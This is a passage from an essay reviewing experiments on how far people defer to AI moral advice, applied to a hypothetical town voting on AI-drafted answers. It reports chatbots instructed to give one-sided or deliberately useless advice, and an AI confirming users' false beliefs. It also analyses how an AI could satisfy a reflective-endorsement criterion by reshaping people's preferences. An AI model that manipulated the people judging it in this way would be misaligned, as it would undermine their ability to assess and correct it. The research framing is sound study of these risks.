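Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three experiments in Britain for *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others rather than trolley problems. In one conflict, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 for it online.

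In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice, and marked what should be done on a 100-point slider from selfish to altruistic. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants thought it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

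This comparison between authors is imprecise because it includes so few people. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. The earlier trolley experiment with ChatGPT's contradictory advice analysed about four times as many people and also found that the author hardly mattered, which makes the result easier to believe.

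The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record matters. The 490 participants first gave their own answer to the laptop dilemma or to one about a used car. They then typed two problems of their own into a chatbot called AdviceAI and read its advice on a third. It gave half of them sensible advice, but the researchers had instructed it to give the others useless advice that looked useful. One of these participants asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, and AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the sensible version at 38 and the useless version at −33.

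AdviceAI then appeared to advise them on the dilemma they had already answered, and they answered it again. The advice was actually one of the GPT-4o passages from the first experiment, so it was coherent in both groups. The table shows how far the average answer moved, as estimated by Landes and colleagues' statistical model.

| Advice on the dilemma | After sensible replies | After silly replies |
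|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 6 points more altruistic | 11 points more altruistic |
| Selfish | 18 points more selfish | 18 points more selfish |

A chatbot that had just given silly replies was at least as persuasive as one that had given sensible replies. The two kinds of advice moved people 24 points apart after sensible replies and 29 points apart after silly ones. Allowing for sampling error, giving sensible replies first could have widened this gap by about 5 points at most.

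This matters for Karl, whose deference was easiest to defend by pointing to the AI's good record on the town's familiar questions. Participants did notice the record. They rated the silly version much less trustworthy and said they were less willing to follow it, but its advice moved their answers just as far. It may have been sensible for them to judge each reply separately, since they believed they were helping to improve an experimental system, and its last piece of advice was plainly better than the earlier ones.

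In the first experiment, advice that people thought came from an AI had a clear effect in only three of the six dilemmas. The researchers chose the laptop and used-car dilemmas from those three, so the shifts in this experiment are probably larger than usual.

The third experiment came closest to the test that the defence of ratification needs. All 663 participants used the sensible version of AdviceAI and then read selfish advice on a dilemma they had already answered. One group got the earlier passage with its reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. Another group got only a recommendation, padded to the length of the other passages with a neutral retelling of the dilemma. The last group got absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels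 predicted that selling for more would make the seller a legend.

People who read the good reasons or no reasons moved about 8 points towards the selfish option on average, with no significant difference between the two groups. People who read the absurd reasons moved 7 points the other way.

Participants' own accounts didn't match these results. Those who had read good reasons agreed more strongly that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, though they hadn't moved significantly further than those who had read none. The town therefore can't find out how many voters are like Tomas by asking whether the AI's reasons convinced them.

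### Following advice that seems good enough

Landes and colleagues conclude that people look over advice for signs that something is wrong and, if they find none, move towards whatever it recommends. They compare this to how people check AI-written computer code or routine emails for obvious problems without studying them closely enough to know whether they are right. They call this deference because the recommendation moves people, while the reasons matter only if they put people off.

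Suppose a resident named Irene skims the page for answer A, finds nothing silly in it and votes yes. Unlike Karl, who relies on the AI's record and doesn't read the page, she doesn't consider the record and would have accepted the page just as willingly from a philosopher.

If neither the author nor the reasons matter much to Irene, she may be anchoring, like Ruth, rather than deferring to anyone. The experiments can't fully separate these explanations. But a pure anchor should pull people towards it whatever comes with it, as the number on the wheel of fortune did. People moved away from the recommendation that came with the squirrels, so they must have been doing some checking.

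The value of Irene's vote as evidence depends on whether pages for unfaithful answers contain visible faults more often than pages for faithful ones. Suppose she would object to 5% of the pages for faithful answers and 15% of the pages for unfaithful ones. A yes from her then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. If the answer had a 50% chance of being faithful before she voted, a yes raises that to 53% and a no lowers it to 25%.

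Even this small value depends on the AI making visible mistakes. Bad writing may reveal that an AI has misunderstood the town, but an AI that writes well can misunderstand it just as thoroughly and give Irene nothing to object to. As AI systems become better writers, approval from people like her will become weaker evidence, unless the systems also become better at working out what the town's values imply.

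### The same result on the bridge

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, who had earlier tested ChatGPT's contradictory trolley advice, ran a further experiment on whether its arguments mattered. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), they analysed 1,269 people's answers to the bridge dilemma. Participants read a ChatGPT answer for or against pushing the stranger, either in full or without its argument. As before, the researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". The table shows the share of people who thought it right to push after reading the advice.

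| Advice and stated source | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Push, from a moral adviser | 75% | 78% |
| Push, from ChatGPT | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push, from a moral adviser | 18% | 19% |
| Don't push, from ChatGPT | 27% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of more than 40 percentage points in every comparison, but adding an argument made no statistically significant difference in any of them. Recommendations without an argument had slightly more effect. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the argument added at most about 3 points to the average gap of about 50 points between the two recommendations. This is stronger evidence than the laptop experiment that the reasons had little effect, although it covers only one dilemma and two short texts that ChatGPT wrote in 2022.

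Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow such advice to escape the distress of choosing between two bad options, and so welcome a recommendation whether or not it comes with an argument. As evidence, they note that participants who followed the advice thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than the moral adviser but found its advice more plausible, although the text was identical. These participants may have followed the advice first and then convinced themselves that it made sense.

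That explanation is speculative, because the experiment didn't measure whether the advice relieved anyone's distress. The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), says only that advice might offer an easy way out. The explanation also fits the laptop dilemma less well, because people moved towards a bare recommendation there too, even though a choice about $100 is unlikely to cause much distress. Tamura and colleagues found that people changed their verdicts more often when they considered a dilemma difficult, as the escape explanation would predict. But people who are unsure of an answer may also change it for reasons unrelated to relief.

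Residents of the town could avoid a hard question by not voting. The vote may show less of this effect than the experiments do if those who find the software question most uncomfortable stay at home, and more if they vote because the page has made the question feel easy.

### Whether people see the AI as a moral expert

People might follow a bare recommendation because they think the AI knows more about ethics than they do. Several studies have found that people rate its moral writing highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 Americans compared ten pairs of short passages about whether an act was wrong, with one passage in each pair written by GPT-4 and the other by a philosophy undergraduate. Without knowing that an AI had written any of them, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, trustworthy,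 rational and fair. Their preference was consistent but not overwhelming. Across the ten pairs, they agreed more with GPT-4 about two more times than they did with the student.

These ratings don't show that GPT-4 changed anybody's verdict. In one pair, both passages condemned a man for robbing someone at gunpoint, so people who preferred GPT-4's passage could only have preferred how it made the point. When participants later learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, four in five identified it more than half the time, and many mentioned word choice and length as clues. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style.

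In a 2025 paper, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, though not significantly more nuanced. In the same paper, GPT-4o had a small advantage over ordinary people.

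Experts may be less impressed by AI moral advice than the general public, but the evidence is thin. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), people chose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's without knowing who had written which. Members of the public preferred GPT-4's advice 60% of the time, business students 51%, and a small panel of ethics academics and clergy 56%. Only the public's preference was clearly above chance.

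In their main study, 642 people saw dilemmas from the same column. Before seeing any advice, they said they would rather get it from an AI in 27% of cases. Other participants, who read both pieces of advice with the authors named, thought the AI's was more useful in 47% of cases. Some of this increase may have come from the wording, because the first group said whom they would prefer to ask and the second said which advice was more useful. In four dilemmas, the AI did worse once people had read its advice. Meincke and colleagues noticed afterwards that Appiah had said clearly what to do in these cases, while the AI had been more abstract. This could be another sign that people want a recommendation, though four cases chosen after the event can't establish it.

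High ratings would explain why people follow an AI only if people who rated it more highly also moved further towards its answers, which they didn't in the experiments by Landes and colleagues. Participants trusted the philosopher more than the AI, and the sensible chatbot much more than the silly one, but they didn't move further towards the answers of the philosopher or the sensible chatbot.

A study with real donations found the opposite mismatch, in which a highly rated adviser had little influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or without advice. Participants found the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots justified their recommendations more often. But average donations didn't differ between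 the three groups. The averages could hide some influence if advice led some people to give more and others less. Even so, the town shouldn't use a survey of how much residents trust the AI to estimate how much its page will influence them.

### What the missing difference can establish

Landes and colleagues infer deference partly from finding no significant difference between good reasons and none. But their experiment was designed to detect a fairly large difference, so it could have missed a smaller one. Their reported averages imply that people moved about 10 points when the recommendation came with good reasons and 7 when it came with none. Allowing for sampling error, the reasons could have added anything from nothing to about 7 points, which would have doubled the recommendation's effect. The bridge experiment leaves less room for a missed difference, but anyone reading that dilemma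 can already see the argument for pushing the stranger, which is that five lives are more than one.

The supposedly good reasons in the laptop experiment may also have been weak. All of them supported the selfish option, because selfish advice had influenced people more in the second experiment. In the first experiment, participants had rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Weak reasons wouldn't have much effect on people who weigh reasons carefully, so the small effect is partly what the defender would expect. Somebody who already wanted the extra $100 might also have taken the recommendation as permission. The effect of altruistic advice, which involves giving something up, may depend more on the reasons given.

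Deference is also hard to infer because people can supply reasons themselves. Everyone knows why they might sell a laptop for more money and why they should keep a promise to an uncle. When AdviceAI recommended the higher price without saying why, participants could easily have thought of the money and given it more weight than before. They would then have been responding to a reason they already had, and the passage with reasons would have added little.

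The software question is different because residents don't see how the town's values connect to the answer. A page with only the recommendation "require the dead man's consent" might not have shown Tomas that connection, but the comparison with a forged signature did. Reasons could therefore matter more on new questions than they did in these experiments. They could also matter less, because people who find a question unfamiliar and complicated may not feel able to judge the arguments. Landes and colleagues, for example, expect people to be particularly likely to defer on complex questions in bioethics.

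In the small experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, the recorded AI seemed to have more influence when it justified its answers. The paper suggests that participants worked the AI's arguments into their own reasoning. However, in interviews, many of those who had heard the justifications mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority, its access to humanity's ethical norms and its freedom from emotional bias. These reasons to trust the AI would apply equally if it had argued for the opposite answer, so the justifications may have worked mainly by making the AI sound qualified.

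The laptop experiment shows that people will reject an absurd argument about squirrels, but an AI that has misunderstood the town would make a subtler mistake, such as arguing from a value the town doesn't hold. Researchers could test whether people notice this by adapting the method of *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which used language models to write advice that varied the recommendation separately from the values cited to support it. One group of residents would read answer A with an argument from the town's own rule about consent, a second would read it with an equally polished argument that personal autonomy outweighs every family tie, and a third would read it with no argument.

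If the argument from consent won many more votes than the other two pages, residents would probably be checking the reasons against their own values, as the defender hopes. If the two arguments won about the same number of votes, and both won more than the bare recommendation, the reasons would be persuading people without helping them judge fidelity. If all three pages did equally well, the town would have good reason to think residents were mostly following the recommendation.

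## Whether the change lasts and whether later reflection would undo it

If many residents are like Irene, who found nothing silly on the page and voted yes, the page's influence might wear off once they stop thinking about it. The town could wait a couple of months and ask again. By then Ruth may have forgotten which answer she read first, and Tomas may no longer be convinced by the comparison with a forged signature. Under this proposal, any approval that survives reflection counts as the community's own.

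A second vote improves on the first only if approval of unfaithful answers fades faster than approval of faithful ones. In the suggestible town, an approval has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.19. Suppose that two months later the town still approves 90% of the faithful answers it had accepted, but only 45% of the unfaithful ones. An answer that passes both votes then has a ratio of about 2.4, which raises the probability of fidelity from 50% to 70%. But if the town still approves 90% of both kinds, the ratio stays at 1.19 and the second vote adds no evidence.

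### A chatbot's influence after two weeks

The most direct evidence on how long an AI's influence lasts comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, an experiment by Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong. The 53 participants, whose average age was 23, rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a judge taking a criminal case in which a friend is the defendant, and a teacher hitting a pupil on the hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

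After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed what they had just read and pushed them towards leniency if their rating was above 5 and towards strictness if it was below. For the other four, a different chatbot made small talk, for instance about whether they preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts once more.

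The table shows average ratings for all 47 returning participants, except in the first row, which covers only the 26 who had given at least one low rating that the chatbot could try to raise.

| | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Small talk | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

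Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings two weeks after the chat didn't differ significantly from those just after it. They contrast this persistence with earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. If that contrast holds, waiting would help less in a town whose residents had talked to an AI than in one whose residents had copied each other.

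The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where some would have moved anyway. Suppose a participant would normally give the judge a 6 but was in a severe mood and gave him an 8. When she rates him again, she will probably give a number closer to 6, whatever the chatbot said. This effect, called regression to the mean, looks exactly like persuasion here. The small-talk average can't reveal it because high ratings that drift down offset low ratings that drift up.

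Teng and colleagues addressed this by splitting the acts in the small-talk condition into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had first rated below it. Neither group's ratings changed much over the five minutes, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about did. The immediate effect is therefore probably real, although five minutes of neutral discussion of the act might have produced some of it.

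The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, high ratings in the small-talk group fell significantly, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the two groups moved closer together. The study's supplement presents this as a sign that the persuasion held, but it could also mean that the small-talk group was making the same change later. Comparing the total change from first rating to last among people who started at similar levels would settle this, but the supplement doesn't report that comparison. For low ratings, the groups didn't differ significantly in how they changed after the first day, but that test included only about 20 people.

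Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk, though it is hard to know what they meant by calling a conversation about cats convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of being influenced. That would fit the earlier finding that readers of ChatGPT's moral advice underestimated its effect on them, but nobody asked these participants whether they had noticed the chatbot trying to persuade them.

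A lasting change could be the result of good reflection. The researchers instructed the chatbot to help people reach a rating that was "more justified and more reflective". To make people stricter, it raised matters such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives, and to make them more lenient, it raised motives and the pressure of the situation. A thoughtful friend might mention any of these, but would probably mention considerations on both sides, whereas the chatbot chose those that suited the direction it was pushing. Two weeks later, a participant who had learned something could give the same rating as one who had heard only one side.

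### Arbitrary values that hold together

A judgement that lasts for years and fits everything else a person says can still have started arbitrarily. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and said whether they would pay that many dollars for each item. They then named the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy something at a price based on their answers.

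Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. The number affected how much they offered, but their offers still made sense relative to each other. Anyone who saw only one student's prices would have thought the student knew what the items were worth to her.

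The students might have been unsure how good the products were, so in the next experiment 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second noise before saying how much money they would need to hear it again. Before they named a price, the researchers asked some of them whether they would do it for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50. People who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. They set prices nine times, often hearing the noise in between, but the gap between the groups didn't close.

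Trading with other people didn't close the gap either. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against each other to be paid to hear the noise, after everyone in a group had considered the same first price. Bids within each group became more alike over time, but groups that started at a dollar earned 59 cents per noise on average, and groups that started at 10 cents earned 8 cents. If moral judgements behave similarly, two months of discussion could bring the residents closer to each other without bringing them closer to what they would have thought if they had read answer B.

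In a further experiment, people considered three prices in turn, each with a different noise, and the first price still mattered more than the latest one. One group went up from 10 cents to 90, and the other went down from 90 to 10. For the last noise, the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and the group that started at 90 asked for 63.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people treat their first decision as a precedent and try to make later ones consistent with it. The town would do the same if it used answer A to settle later questions, such as the one about the dead singer. If somebody then proposes reconsidering answer A, residents can point out how well it fits the rules they have made since, but it fits because they derived those rules from it. A person seeking reflective equilibrium has the same problem if one of the judgements she is trying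 to fit together came from an anchor.

In another version of the noise experiment, participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or having a blood test. Those with high social security numbers demanded much more money to hear it but didn't rank it as any worse. So an anchor may change one kind of answer without changing a person's other comparisons. Residents who had drifted towards answer A might still give an undistorted reply if asked whether software speaking for their father would upset them more than a stranger reading out his letters.

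Later attempts to repeat the pricing results have had mixed success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. According to a summary from the Nottingham School of Economics, another replication, by Maniadis, Tufano and List, suggested a more modest effect than the original. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, argue that Maniadis, Tufano and List's results were entirely consistent with the original and that the three misread them as a failure to replicate it.

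The size of the effect seems to depend on what people are judging. According to *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), a large project found anchoring on factual questions across 36 samples, with a stronger effect than in the original studies, but replications with product prices have been inconsistent. None of these experiments involved moral questions, so the town can't infer from them how strongly its first answer would influence later ones. They do show that consistency is poor evidence of where a judgement came from, since the business students' prices were consistent whatever number they started with.

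### Defending a position one never took

The town might ask for reasons as well as votes, assuming that people who can still defend answer A after two months really hold it. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, gives reason to doubt that assumption. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire on a clipboard and asked how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. When participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue pulled off part of the sheet and exposed reversed versions of two statements. The ratings did not change, so someone who had agreed that risking harm to the innocent is wrong now appeared to have agreed that it can be permissible.

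The experimenter then asked them to explain some of their answers, including the two reversed ones. Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one of the changes, and many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Some may have misread a statement or been reluctant to tell the experimenter that the form was wrong. But they could all have produced the "reasons" the town would ask for.

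A later study suggests that giving such reasons can make the false position last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of 140 people's answers to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Some only confirmed their supposed answers, while others also explained them. When they answered the same questions a week later, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, but those who had explained their answers had shifted considerably more. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

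This is a problem for the proposal to wait, because residents who reflect on answer A will mostly be explaining to themselves and their neighbours why they voted for it. Karl had no reasons when he voted. After two months of defending his vote at the bakery, he may have several good ones and sincerely believe they were his reasons all along. But those reasons could also follow from the town's values. Tomas, too, might have understood his own view of consent only once he had to argue for it.

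### Letting the later self decide

Some accounts of AI alignment build the second vote into their definition of success. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people's preferences change through their dealings with AI systems, so developers can't simply aim to satisfy the preferences people have now. One of their conditions is reflective endorsement, which requires that a person looking back at the end of some period doesn't reject what happened. In their notation, $\tau$ is the whole course of events, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the final time $T$, and $D$ measures how dissatisfied she is with $\tau$ when she judges it by $\theta_T$. The AI may behave in a certain way only if

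$$D(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of dissatisfaction one is prepared to tolerate.

But $\theta_T$ depends partly on what the AI does. In Kanwal and Tran's own account of how preferences develop, the AI's actions at each step help determine what the person prefers at the next. An AI could therefore meet the condition either by doing what the person will approve of or by changing her so that she approves of what it did.

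Suppose reading answer A's page makes residents care more about consent, and reading answer B's page makes them care more about family authority. The invented figures below show, on a scale from 0 to 100, how dissatisfied they would be with each answer two months later.

| | Residents who read the page for A | Residents who read the page for B |
|---|---|---|
| Town adopts answer A | 5 | 40 |
| Town adopts answer B | 40 | 5 |

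If the town tolerates a dissatisfaction of up to 10, each answer passes when the residents judging it have read its own page. A test of later endorsement would then pass two contradictory answers, and the AI would decide between them by choosing which page the residents read. The same could happen if the influence were much slower, and looking further ahead wouldn't help if the residents kept building on the answer they had adopted.

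Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran require bounded influence, a condition that compares the person's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI. It limits both the total difference over the period and the difference at any one step. This would rule out an AI that remade a person's values, even if she endorsed the change afterwards.

It is less useful for a close question like the town's. Suppose a resident's support for answer A would have been 48 out of 100 without the page and is 53 after she reads it. A reasonable limit might well allow a 5-point change, but this one turns her no into a yes. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop the AI from pointing out a connection she had missed.

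Comparing people with how they would be without intervention also raises a moral problem. Kanwal and Tran accept that this baseline is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, because changing those preferences may be an improvement. But someone has to decide which changes are improvements, and the changed person's approval can't settle that.

They also mention that endorsement could be required throughout a period instead of only at its end. If the period began before the AI's page appeared, the residents' earlier views would also count. This would protect them from an AI that talked them into something they had always opposed, but it would also give a veto to people who hadn't yet thought about the question, like the Americans of 1800 in Yudkowsky's example.

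### Who comes to regret an AI's judgement

A second vote would still be useful if people who had adopted an unsuitable judgement tended to notice and regret it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such regret in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models classified the conversations and summarised the patterns. Severe cases of users handing their moral judgements over to the AI appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations.

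In the moderate and severe cases, users almost always asked directly for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back against the answer. Some asked whether a partner was manipulative, accepted the AI's description of the partner's character, and appeared to end the relationship because of it. Because these users sought a judgement, they may be more willing to accept one than residents who receive a page they didn't ask for.

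Sharma and colleagues found no case in the 1.5 million conversations where a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that went against their own values. This is weak reassurance, because the method could detect such a case only if the user said so in the same conversation. It would miss users who never saw the mistake, as well as users who saw it a month later and would probably not go back to tell the chatbot.

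Some users expressed regret after sending partners or relatives messages that the AI had written. They came back saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. But most users who had come to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that the AI had confirmed kept believing them, even after losing money or damaging relationships.

Ratings from users show a similar split. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Approval was above average when users handed over moral judgements and when they had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that didn't fit them. This is partly a result of the method, since the AI often classified a conversation this way because the user expressed regret,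 and users who had changed without noticing would be among the satisfied ones.

The messages had an advantage over the beliefs because people replied to them. A user who sent her sister a cold, polished paragraph soon found out how it sounded. If the town waits two months and nobody uses the software, residents will have little to reflect on except their own arguments. If a few families try it, they may find that it comforts the widow, or that it invents opinions her husband never had, and residents could take that into account in the second vote.

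The answer the town adopts in the meantime affects what it can discover this way. Under answer B, families will use the software without the dead person's consent, and some may publicly regret it. Under answer A, no family will hear the software speak for someone who didn't agree to it, so a resident who would have changed her mind on hearing it won't get the chance. Answer A could therefore keep its majority for years, even if it would have lost that majority after a month under answer B.

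## Asking people before they see the AI's answer

To learn what residents would have thought if they had never read the AI's page, the town has to ask some of them before they read it, because a second vote can't show this. This blind elicitation can measure views that the page hasn't affected. It might also protect people, because a resident who has already worked out an answer may be harder to sway when she sees the AI's. But a procedure can measure people's views well without protecting them much.

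### Four ways to ask first

The simplest method is to ask the same people twice. Residents read a plain description of the software, say what the rule should be and rate their confidence. They then read the AI's page and answer again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) is a recent example. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that without a first answer, nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with the AI was influenced by it or already held that view.

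Some people change their answer when asked again, whatever they have read in between. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, registered a trial that controls for this. Everyone answers first, but only one group then sees AI advice. If a community split its residents the same way and asked everyone twice, it could subtract the change among those who hadn't seen the AI's answer from the change among those who had.

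Another method is to divide residents at random into two groups and have one answer without reading the page and the other after reading it. Each resident answers only once, so nobody feels bound by an earlier answer, but the town can't tell whose views the page changed.

The town could also let people deliberate and vote before they see the AI's answer. It would give a group neutral background material on how the software works and who might use it. The group would discuss the question for a day, then vote privately. This produces a considered view instead of a first reaction, but measuring that view precisely takes more people because members of a group influence each other. If 400 residents deliberate in groups of ten, and the correlation between members' votes is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 210 people answering alone.

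Finally, the AI can write its answer in advance and a notary can seal it in an envelope. Once the group has reached its own answer, the notary opens the envelope and everyone compares the two. Because the group hasn't seen the AI's answer, it can't drift towards it, and the seal stops the AI from redrafting its answer after the vote. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar procedure for ordinary decisions, called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their shared answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person judges. The paper reports that keeping the judgements independent improved accuracy. In the town, a second group could take the place of the second person.

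A match with the sealed answer is only as informative as the group's judgement is reliable. Suppose the town's values support one of two answers, and a deliberating group finds it 80% of the time. The group will then match a faithful sealed answer 80% of the time and an unfaithful one 20% of the time. If the sealed answer had a 50% chance of being faithful beforehand, a match raises that to 80%. If the group finds the right answer only 55% of the time, a match raises it only to 55%.

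### A worked example with two groups of 400

Suppose the town randomly picks 800 residents and gives them all the same description of the software. Half then choose between answers A and B without learning which one the AI prefers. The other half read the AI's page for answer A before they choose.

| | Asked blind | Shown answer A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose answer A | 58% | 75% | 17 points |
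| 95% margin of error | about 5 points | about 4 points | about 6 points |

The 58% estimates how many residents would choose answer A unaided, given this description and this question. The 75% estimates how many would choose it if the whole town read the page. The difference between them estimates the exposure effect, and its margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{400} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} \approx 0.064$$

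The true effect is therefore probably between about 11 and 23 points. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the town would learn little more than that the page had some effect.

In this example, the page enlarged an existing majority. If only 45% had chosen answer A blind, the page would have created the majority, and the town would have much less reason to treat the vote as its own view. Even with 58% choosing it blind, at least 17 of every 75 people who chose answer A after reading the page would have chosen differently without it.

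The 17 points are a net figure. The page might have won over 17 residents in every 100 and lost none, or won over 25 and put off 8. Asking the same people twice would help distinguish these cases.

Both groups also have to answer the same question. Some residents would accept either answer but prefer B. If the blind group chose between A and B while the other group only said whether it accepted A, these residents would count against A in the blind group and for it in the other. The town would then find an exposure effect even if the page had changed nobody's mind.

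### Whether answering first protects people

People who have made a moral decision can still change it when advice opposes them. Wolff (2026) tested this in the last of four studies in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg. The 356 participants chose between two options in the switch and bridge versions of the trolley dilemma and in two everyday dilemmas about helping a neighbour and a homeless man. After each choice, they read two sentences of advice that randomly supported or opposed it. They were told the advice came from ChatGPT half the time, on average, and otherwise from an earlier participant, shown with a portrait. They then used a slider to say how likely they were to make the same decision again.

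When the advice contradicted participants, they switched to the other option about 15% of the time. The table shows how this rate varied with the option recommended.

| Dilemma | Changed after advice to avoid harm or be altruistic | Changed after advice to sacrifice one person or be selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 32% | 5% |
| Switch | 13% | 13% |
| Neighbour | 35% | 11% |
| Homeless man | 25% | 10% |

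Some of these groups were small. The 32% in the bridge dilemma, for instance, is 10 of the 31 people who had first chosen to push the stranger. But in three of the four dilemmas, people who had chosen the less respectable option were more likely to change their answer. Wolff suggests that the advice gave them an acceptable way to return to a social norm. Some may have been embarrassed, while others may have remembered a value they held all along. If answer A sounds like respect for the dead and answer B sounds like convenience, answering first may protect residents who chose B less than those who chose A.

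No group in the study answered twice without advice, so some of the people who changed their choice might have done so anyway. The cases where advice supported the original choice provide a partial comparison. In the everyday dilemmas, Wolff used a statistical model to estimate that people who had chosen selfishly kept their choice 93% of the time when the advice supported it and 76% of the time when the advice opposed it. But supportive advice may have kept some people from changing their choice.

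Wolff also concludes that even people who kept their choice moved their slider ratings towards the advice. His analysis doesn't establish this, because nobody gave a slider rating before reading the advice. The analysis also compares people who received opposite advice because they had made opposite choices. Those who read altruistic advice in these trials had all chosen selfishly, so the two groups would have given different ratings even if everyone had ignored the advice.

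Reversals were about twice as common in Tamura and colleagues' experiment, which used longer counterarguments. Everyone in both studies answered first, so neither study can show how much doing so protected them.

To measure that, researchers have to show some people the AI's answer immediately. They have mostly used tasks that have right answers. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early experiment, asked 199 people to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. When the simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. The pooled rate was 48% for people who had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or request the suggestion. These three methods didn't differ significantly, so the improvement can't be credited to answering first in particular. People in the pooled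 group still found the right ingredient only 27% of the time on these questions, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

A small study of professionals, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), found a more modest difference. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who saw the AI's assessment immediately reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% among those who made their own diagnosis first. The second group changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. They were no more accurate overall, because they rejected good advice as well as bad.

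The same problem appears in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), which reports three preregistered experiments where people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one, participants first decided unaided and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs. They followed its advice less often than people who saw it alongside the photographs, including when it was correct. The two groups' overall performance didn't differ significantly.

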